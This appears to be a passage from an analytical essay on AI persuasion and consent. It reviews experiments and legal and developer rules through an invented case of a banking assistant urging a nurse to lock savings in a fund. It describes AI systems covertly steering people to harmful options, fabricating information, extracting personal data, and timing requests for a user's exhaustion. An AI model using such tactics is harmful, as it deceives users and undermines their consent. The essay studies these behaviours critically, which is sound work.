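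Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI had produced genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost about seven dollars. People who hardly care which book they get are easy to move, so the result may not apply to Mira, who cares much more about £20,000.

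Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI could steer people toward harmful options. Their 233 participants imagined buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or handling an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options before and after talking to GPT-4o. One option best suited the person in the scenario, and the others were harmful, such as a product that probably didn't exist.

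When the AI was secretly trying to promote a harmful option, about 60% of financial decisions shifted towards it. With a neutral AI, 28% or 36% did (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the hidden aim and 13% with the neutral AI. Giving the AI a list of known psychological tactics made almost no difference. The choices were hypothetical and the products had no brands. The AI also sometimes fabricated information, so the results are partly evidence about fraud.

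*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested decisions closer to Mira's choice about the fund. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to an AI that favoured one of the funds, and could then stake a small bonus on their plan. The comparison group read cards that were also one-sided. The AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, and got more people to stake their bonus.

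The health studies, about invented food supplements, had different results. The AI told to use manipulative tactics reversed more preferences than the cards did, while the AI given only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Neither significantly changed what people were willing to do. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a company couldn't safely use a British trial to predict how its assistant would affect Indian customers.

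### Getting people to agree

Consent is an answer to a request, and a few experiments have directly measured whether people agree to one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People who heard the AI's case were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The two studies involved 14,779 people, and the conversations took about seven minutes.

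Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. That makes it less alarming, because someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons may only have needed to be asked. Mira's assistant would likewise most easily persuade customers who were already considering investing.

Across the different models and instructions, the effect on support for a petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing it, so a study of opinions is a poor guide to how often an AI will get people to agree to a request. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A combination of all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points.

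*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people for donations to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. After a text chat with a canvasser or the AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers were used to better conditions than text chat, and participants had only £1 at stake, but the donations were real.

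People who tell a chatbot something private also lose some control over that information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) built chatbots to draw out personal information and tested them in a randomised trial with 502 participants. These chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than harmless ones. Strategies that used the social side of privacy worked best and kept people's sense of risk low.

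Companies can get similar results without AI. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) studied dark patterns, which are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse people, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express what they want. The researchers offered participants identity theft protection. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody paid (University of Chicago Law School, *Dark Patterns*). On an ordinary page, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones (Strahilevitz, slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022).

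These gains of 15 and 31 points are at least as large as many of the AI effects, though the requests were too different to rank fairly. The University of Chicago Law School also reports that people who saw the mild version were less likely to respond angrily than those who saw the aggressive one. As with the AI that hid its sales pitch, gentler influence got fewer people to agree but attracted less attention. However, an inspector who looks at a web page once can know what every customer sees, which isn't true of an AI that can write something new for each customer.

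### What people notice

In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some received ordinary replies, some received replies containing personalised advertisements, and some received replies containing the same kind of advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it.

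Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Those who talked to the larger model, GPT-4o, rated it more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. Once the topic of advertising came up, many called the practice manipulative. Each version of the experiment had only about 30 people, and Tang and colleagues measured impressions, not purchases. One participant complained that the chatbot had said no when asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, which a rule against lying would at least cover.

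Some participants in Sabour and colleagues' study were more alert and mentioned possible hidden motives without being asked. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative AI did so, compared with 29% of those who talked to the one with the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%. More people may have had suspicions without mentioning them.

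A false statement is harder to notice than a sales pitch. In the political conversations described below, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". If Mira is no better at spotting falsehoods, she can't enforce the rule against them herself, and somebody else has to check the assistant's claims.

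### Where the AI's advantage comes from

Before the donation study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which humans and AI models argued by text for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, persuaders from the general public moved people's views by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 14. Debaters who then trained against the AI for eight hours moved them by 9.7 points.

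The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. Without those limits, it produced replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted version. Developers could therefore follow Allen and colleagues' proposal that AI should be no more persuasive than human researchers by capping its speed and the length of its replies. The caps would have to be lower still to match an ordinary research nurse instead of a champion debater.

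An AI that persuades people by giving them information does not necessarily help them give informed consent. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accuracy varied widely between models. Rewarding an assistant only for transfers would do little to favor true claims over false ones. Even if all 37 claims were true, Mira might overlook the one about the five-year lock.

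Tailoring political arguments to a person seems to add less persuasive power than one might expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg and covering 91,000 conversations, tested several ways of doing this. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and her reasons for it, trained them on people's demographic and political data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The gains were small compared with those from using larger models or training models to persuade.

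The last of these methods is much like what Mira's assistant does with its forecasts, so the result counts against the idea that an assistant gains most by finding a different presentation for each customer. It makes it more plausible that a few presentations work on nearly everybody. The question is still open, because Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and others that did find a significant advantage for messages tailored to people's psychology, and because none of these models had two years of a person's bank records.

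The effects on opinion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

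This is reassuring about lasting changes to people's beliefs, but much less reassuring about consent, because the assistant's influence on Mira only has to last until she says yes. The fund then keeps her money for five years. A waiting period would help if it outlasted the influence, but these follow-ups came too late to show whether a week is long enough.

All these participants had also signed up for a study, usually for pay, which gave them a reason to keep reading, whereas Mira can close the app. But she uses it every month to pay her bills, while the experiments mostly involved a single session with an unfamiliar AI.

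### From a changed mind to invalid consent

None of these results shows that anybody's consent was invalid. If the assistant explains inflation and Mira joins the fund because she now understands it, her consent is valid even though the assistant changed her mind. Most of the experiments compared persuasion with a neutral chat, a list or a set of cards, so the effects they measured combine good arguments, bad arguments and simple reminders. The petition study's 19.7-point effect might come entirely from people who heard a good case and agreed with it.

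The results still matter to the five views, because each view needs something different from the people it protects.

| View | If influence is strong but noticed | If it is strong and unnoticed | If it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-neutral rules | Disclosure may be enough, provided that people who notice can resist | The list needs a limit on control that exempts good arguments | The list is close to sufficient |
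| What the asker has a right to do | People can complain about unfair methods, but strength alone proves nothing | Someone has to inspect the asker's methods, because the people it wrongs won't complain | Unfair methods seldom cause the yes, so they seldom invalidate it |
| The person's own endorsement | People can accept or reject the influence as it happens | They can judge it only after it has worked and someone has explained it | There is little to endorse or reject |
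| Fair procedure | A warning and a waiting period may do | Someone other than the AI has to make the request | The safeguards may cost more than they save |
| Consent that permits less | Limits make sense only where noticing doesn't help | Limits should cover every costly or irreversible decision | Limits mostly obstruct people whose yes was stable |

For small choices, the evidence best fits influence that is strong and unnoticed. Influence that people notice is the more hopeful case, but Salvi and colleagues' results cast doubt on it, because more than half of the people who were warned by a label still chose a sponsored book. A defender of disclosure could answer that those people saw the warning and were happy to take the advice. That is possible, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others because they were picked at random. The same defense would be harder to make for the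 harmful options in Sabour and colleagues' study, but those participants were not warned.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and five others. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Banning these tactics could spare people some unpleasant messages, but an AI that followed the ban might get people to agree just as often.

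There is no comparable evidence for decisions as large as Mira's. A weak effect on her would not be surprising, because cautious savers are hard to talk out of their savings accounts. But with a million customers, changing one decision in a hundred would still mean 10,000 transfers.

### An experiment on consent itself

Researchers could measure how much consent depends on presentation by keeping the facts constant and varying only how the presentation is chosen. Suppose they give each participant £50, and an AI asks for permission to lock it up for a year in return for a chance of a larger sum. An independent panel writes ten truthful presentations, each with the same material facts and a mention of the option to keep the money. In one group, each person gets a presentation drawn at random. In the other, the AI uses what it knows about each person to pick the presentation most likely to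 get a yes.

The difference in acceptance between the two groups is the gain from choosing the presentation. With about 440 people in each group, the researchers would have a 90% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a ten-point gain like the one from 70%-accurate forecasts in the invented population. For the same chance of detecting a three-point gain, they would need about 5,000 people in each group.

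Giving each presentation to a different group and comparing the results shows only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on presentation. If the best presentation gets a yes from 40% and the worst from 25%, at least 15% of people would accept one and refuse the other, but the true figure could be far higher. In the invented population, half the people give answers that depend on presentation, yet every presentation gets a yes from exactly 30% because each wins over as many people as it puts off. Researchers who compared the ten would find no difference. The petition study's eight strategies also produced similar totals, but many people's answers may still have depended on the strategy used.

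The researchers should therefore also ask people twice. A week after people first agree, and before any money is locked up, half of them see the same presentation again and half see a different one, drawn at random. Some people will change their minds whatever they read, and the researchers can estimate how many from the group that sees the same presentation twice. If people in the invented population judged each request without being influenced by their earlier answer, and always gave the same answer to the same wording, the results would look like this.

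| Who chose the first presentation | Said yes the first time | Of these, yes again to the same presentation | Of these, yes again to a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 30.0% | 100% | 60% |
| AI with perfect forecasts | 59.7% | 100% | 45% |

Real people would not reach 100%, and some would stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so the gap between the last two columns would probably understate how much presentation matters. A short quiz about the lock would show whether people who changed their answers had misunderstood the terms. If they knew the terms and still changed their answers, disclosing the same facts more clearly would not help them.

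At the end, the researchers give participants an explanation of how the AI chose its presentation, and each participant decides whether to leave the money locked up. The AI writes the explanation for half of them, and an independent person writes it for the rest. If more people leave the money locked up when the AI wrote the explanation, their endorsement also depends on presentation.

Risking a nurse's savings in such a trial would be unethical, so the stakes would have to stay fairly low. But the company already asks this question of people with £20,000 to lose. It could have its assistant pick the presentation at random for one customer in ten, then publish the acceptance rates for that group and for everyone else. The difference would show how many acceptances came from the company's choice of how to ask.

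## Whether existing rules separate fair influence from manipulation without moral judgement

Published acceptance rates would show how many people agreed because of how the company asked, but not which ways of asking were unfair. Legislators and AI developers have had to write rules about unfairness while philosophers were still debating it. If an inspector could apply one of these rules without moral judgement, the designers of a consent rule could use it without needing a theory of legitimate influence.

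We can test each rule on Mira's case by imagining that she lives where it applies. The assistant has learned that nurses tend to say yes after night shifts, and it writes to her at eight in the morning after her third one. Every sentence in the message is true, and the message mentions the five-year lock once, before four paragraphs on inflation.

### Consent to the use of data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers permission to use personal data, so it wouldn't settle whether the company may move £20,000. It could settle whether the assistant may use Mira's shift pattern to decide when to write to her, if the company relies on her consent for that. Article 4(11) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove her consent. It must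 keep the request separate from other matters and write it in plain language, and she must be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed.

A clerk could check much of this by counting taps on a screen, but "freely given" is harder to check. Article 7(4) covers one kind of case. It requires authorities to take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. That would count against an assistant that stopped paying Mira's bills unless she let it study her shifts for marketing. But if the assistant only asks for permission at eight in the morning, when she is tired, it has imposed no condition, and somebody has to decide whether she consented freely.

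California's privacy statute addresses validity more directly, providing that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". It defines a dark pattern as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The state's regulations make part of this measurable, for example by requiring that the more private option take no more steps than the less private one. An assistant that accepted a yes in one tap but required four for a no would fail. The eight o'clock message offers both answers in one tap, so an inspector would have to rely on "impairing user autonomy". The inspector would first have to decide whether the wording and timing of a chat message are part of an interface.

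### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act covers more than data. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under three conditions. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

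The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Exhaustion after a night shift is a situational factor. In one of the guidelines' examples of manipulation, which is close to Mira's case, a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The guidelines also list "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. The four paragraphs on inflation may be an example.

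The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended any of this. Under the guidelines, it covers techniques a system picked up from its training data or from human feedback, but not merely incidental behaviour by a system whose provider took appropriate precautions. The company would therefore gain nothing by choosing not to find out what its assistant had learned.

The rule works well up to this point, but its wording is less definite about whether Mira's decision was informed. On the European Commission's reading, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Hardly any customers of recommendation services know the last of these, so the word "appreciably" has to exclude most cases. The Commission explains it as a substantial impairment that goes beyond "lawful persuasion", and describes persuasion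 as influence that respects autonomy and supports free choice. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble adds that "common and legitimate commercial practices" which comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An inspector has to know which practices are legitimate before she can apply that exemption.

The guidelines refer readers to data protection law, since a system that meets the GDPR's standards is more likely to be engaged in lawful persuasion. But they also note that information given under the GDPR should avoid "deceptive or manipulative language". The reference is therefore circular for anyone who doesn't already know what manipulation is.

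The condition of significant harm is even harder to apply neutrally to Mira's case. The European Commission counts financial loss as harm and says that long-lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies as significant. If the boiler fails and Mira has to borrow at a high rate to replace it, the harm is easy to identify. But if the boiler keeps working and the fund earns more than her savings account, as such funds usually have, any loss is hard to identify. Somebody must therefore judge how likely the transfer was to be bad for her.

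The condition also makes the ban a poor guide to valid consent. If the assistant sent the same message at the same hour to a nurse with £200,000 in savings, the message would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a) because she could easily pay for a boiler, but her yes would be no freer than Mira's. One of the guidelines' examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm, but that doesn't show that the smokers consented. Where the ban does apply, it prohibits a practice, and its wording doesn't settle whether an agreement obtained that way still binds the person.

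EU consumer law does not require significant harm. The test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision he would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and the assistant wrote for one exhausted nurse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports a legal scholar's warning that reasonable-person tests stop working when companies target a specific person at a specific point in her day. The Commission partly accepts this in its AI Act guidelines, which let authorities consider how a system affected a particular person when the manipulation is personalised.

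The EU may also adopt a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. Even if it arrives on time, the Parliament and the member states can still amend it, and its drafters will have to distinguish fair personalisation from unfair.

### Changed preferences

Suppose the assistant never hurries Mira, but for a year it sends her accurate stories about nurses who invested and did well, until she becomes bolder about money. It then makes a request that nobody could object to in itself, asking her on her day off and mentioning the lock in the first sentence.

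*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticises the Act for this kind of gap. The Act targets the distortion of behaviour and overlooks preferences, so a system could change what people want now and harm them through what they do much later. The paper addresses a draft from June 2023, but the enacted ban still refers to behaviour. The guidelines narrow the gap a little by including interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, and harm that may take time to appear. An authority would still have to connect a year of true stories to one decision and then to a significant harm.

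The three critics want the Act to prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. This would cover the year of stories if they distorted what Mira wants but not if they educated her, and the stories are the same in both cases. The critics' definition of an informed decision has a similar problem. One of its four elements is the absence of manipulative techniques, but the ban identifies unlawful manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions. Combining the two would not help someone who was unsure whether the eight o'clock message was manipulative.

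### Developers' rules and the disclosure test

AI developers can act earlier than a regulator because their rules shape what a model learns to do. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, for example through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

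The Model Spec goes further than the laws in one respect, because it names selective emphasis. That could describe Mira's message, which has four paragraphs on inflation and one mention of the lock. But the agenda belongs to the company, so a defender of the assistant could say that the assistant had no agenda of its own. Every message also emphasises something, so a reader needs an idea of how much space the lock deserved before calling the emphasis selective in the bad sense.

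| Rule | What an inspector can check | What needs moral judgement | The eight o'clock message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 4(11) and 7 | A clear affirmative action; withdrawal as easy as agreement | "Freely given" | Passes the checks, but may not be free |
| California's dark-pattern rule | Number of steps to refuse | "Impairing user autonomy" | Passes the checks, if the rule covers chat at all |
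| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | How often the technique changes decisions, given a baseline | "Manipulative", "appreciably", "significant harm" | Probably manipulative; harm uncertain |
| Anthropic's constitution | False claims of urgency | "Exploit", "relevant", "against their interests" | Probably forbidden |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Whether a given fact is missing | "Relevant", "selective", "agenda" | Depends on whose agenda counts |

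The constitution also offers a test that seems to need no list of fair methods. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. In Mira's case, this test gives the same results as Kiener's justification test. The assistant may open with shift pay to get her attention, but may not time a message for her exhaustion. The test is easy to apply, and the assistant applying it knows which method it is using.

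However, the answer depends on what makes the asker uncomfortable. A shameless salesman is comfortable disclosing almost anything, and a company could train an assistant to be the same. The test works only for an asker that already has a decent sense of what people may resent, which is presumably why Anthropic treats discomfort as a warning sign rather than as the definition of manipulation. The test also fails to detect open pressure. A robber makes his threat openly, and in Kiener's example Carl hid nothing from Alan.

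A company could replace comfort with a measurable test by telling people the method before their agreement counts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers agree to the fund without an explanation, while 450 of another 1,000 agree after reading, "We wrote to you at this hour because tired people agree more often." Then at least 15% of customers would agree only if they weren't told the method. The test needs no theory of influence. But some of those customers may have wanted the fund and refused out of irritation with the company. An influence can also persist after disclosure, as it mostly did when Salvi and colleagues added a warning and labels.

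The company would also have to know what to disclose. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, distinguish hiding the intent to influence from hiding the means. Many rules and definitions cover only part of this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Under that definition, the company could stop manipulating Mira by adding one line about its fee, even if the assistant still chose when to ask her. At the other extreme, Klenk points out that if people must also know how the influence was generated, every unlabelled AI-written message is manipulative.

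Klenk warns that a definition, like a searchlight, brings some cases into view and leaves others in the dark. His example of a doubtful case is a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of his dinner. The assistant hides nothing, so a designer who equates manipulation with hidden influence might never consider whether to prevent this.

### Lists of criteria

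Two groups of researchers have tried to organise the considerations without committing to one definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors use secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (SHAPE), where exogeneity means serving interests other than the influenced person's own.

Incentive and intent come closest to being descriptive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For intent, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites a definition by Ashton that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Mira's assistant fits this definition because it could have written at noon, sees her answer, forecast that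 answer, and earns credit for the transfer. An inspector could also test whether the timing is deliberate by changing Mira's shifts in a simulation and checking whether the message moves to follow her tiredness.

This helps with a problem in the moralized account, where it was unclear whether a learned tactic could count as intentional. But a good teacher also meets all four conditions. A program that picks the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

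Covertness is meant to separate persuasion from manipulation. Under one proposal in the same paper, a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they "meaningfully" assent to it and coerced if they don't. The definition of manipulation then depends on valid assent, so using it to explain valid consent would be circular. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people misjudge what a system is doing, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

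*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* calls the boundary of harmful influence value-laden. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mostly refrain from drawing lines between ethical and unethical influence, and offer their list as a prompt for designers. A designer who wanted to use it as a rule could start by comparing two messages to Mira: the one sent at eight because she would be exhausted, and the one that opened with shift pay so that she would read about the lock.

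| Criterion | Sent at eight because she is exhausted | Opens with shift pay so that she reads on |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes, if attentive readers join more often |
| Intent, on Ashton's definition | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy about the means | Yes | Yes |
| Private information used | Her shifts | Her reading habits |
| Serves the company's interests | Yes | Yes |
| Bypasses her reasoning | Yes | No, it gets her to reason |
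| Harm | Possible | Less likely, since she learns about the lock |

Most readers will think the first message unfair and the second acceptable. Five of the seven criteria treat them alike. The two that separate them are whether the influence bypasses her reasoning and whether it harms her, and these leave most to the inspector's judgement.

Privacy might still provide a firmer rule. Mira gave the assistant her records so that it could pay her bills, and under SHAPE an influence is open to objection if it relies on personal information in a way the person did not expect. A ban on using those records for selling would be fairly easy to enforce. It would stop the eight o'clock message without anyone having to define manipulation, but it would also stop the shift-pay message and the boiler reminder.

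### Whether agreement on clear cases is enough

All these rules contain words like "reasonable" and "legitimate", which courts apply every day. Courts can do so because people agree about many cases, even if they disagree about the theory. For example, nearly everyone would condemn an assistant that invented a deadline and accept one that answered Mira's questions about the lock.

Researchers can measure how far people agree by having several annotators label the same messages. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because annotators who call most messages harmless will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

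Suppose two inspectors read 1,000 of the assistant's messages and each flags 100 as manipulative. Both flag the same 50, each flags another 50 alone, and neither flags the remaining 850. They agree on 90% of the messages, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is only 0.44. When one inspector flags a message, the other flags it only half the time.

A regulator could ban only the 50 messages that both inspectors flagged. This would be predictable and would respect people's disagreements about the other 100. It might be enough against an ordinary salesman, who has a handful of methods and would lose his worst ones. Mira's assistant has many more methods and can search for others. In the invented population from earlier, an assistant with perfect forecasts and ten truthful presentations gets a yes from 59.7% of people. Banning one of the ten lowers this to 59.5%, and banning five lowers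 it to 56.1%, assuming the banned presentations are no more persuasive than the others. Training the assistant under this rule would also push it towards the disputed messages, because those are the most manipulative ones it could still send. Akbulut and colleagues found that an AI could be about as effective with far fewer manipulative tactics, so this worry is more than theoretical.

Agreement on clear cases would be more useful if disputed cases triggered a safeguard instead of being allowed. When the inspectors disagree about a message, the company could be required to have someone independent ask Mira again. The rule would then no longer need to define manipulation exactly, and the company would no longer have a reason to send messages that only just comply.

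The regulator could also return to the idea of banning presentations chosen because they are likely to get a yes. The rule could be "Do not use a forecast of this person's answer to decide how or when to ask her", which contains no word like "autonomy" or "legitimate". An engineer could check compliance by looking at the inputs to the choice, and could repeat the test with Mira's shifts changed. The rule would have prohibited the eight o'clock message whether or not two inspectors agreed about the wording.

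Legislators would still have to defend holding the assistant to a stricter standard than a shopkeeper. The rule also needs an exception for forecasts of what will help Mira understand, because without one the assistant couldn't open with shift pay. If the clearest explanation of the lock is also the one most likely to get a yes, the company will claim the exception. An inspector will then have to ask whether the assistant would have chosen the same explanation if it had made Mira more likely to refuse.
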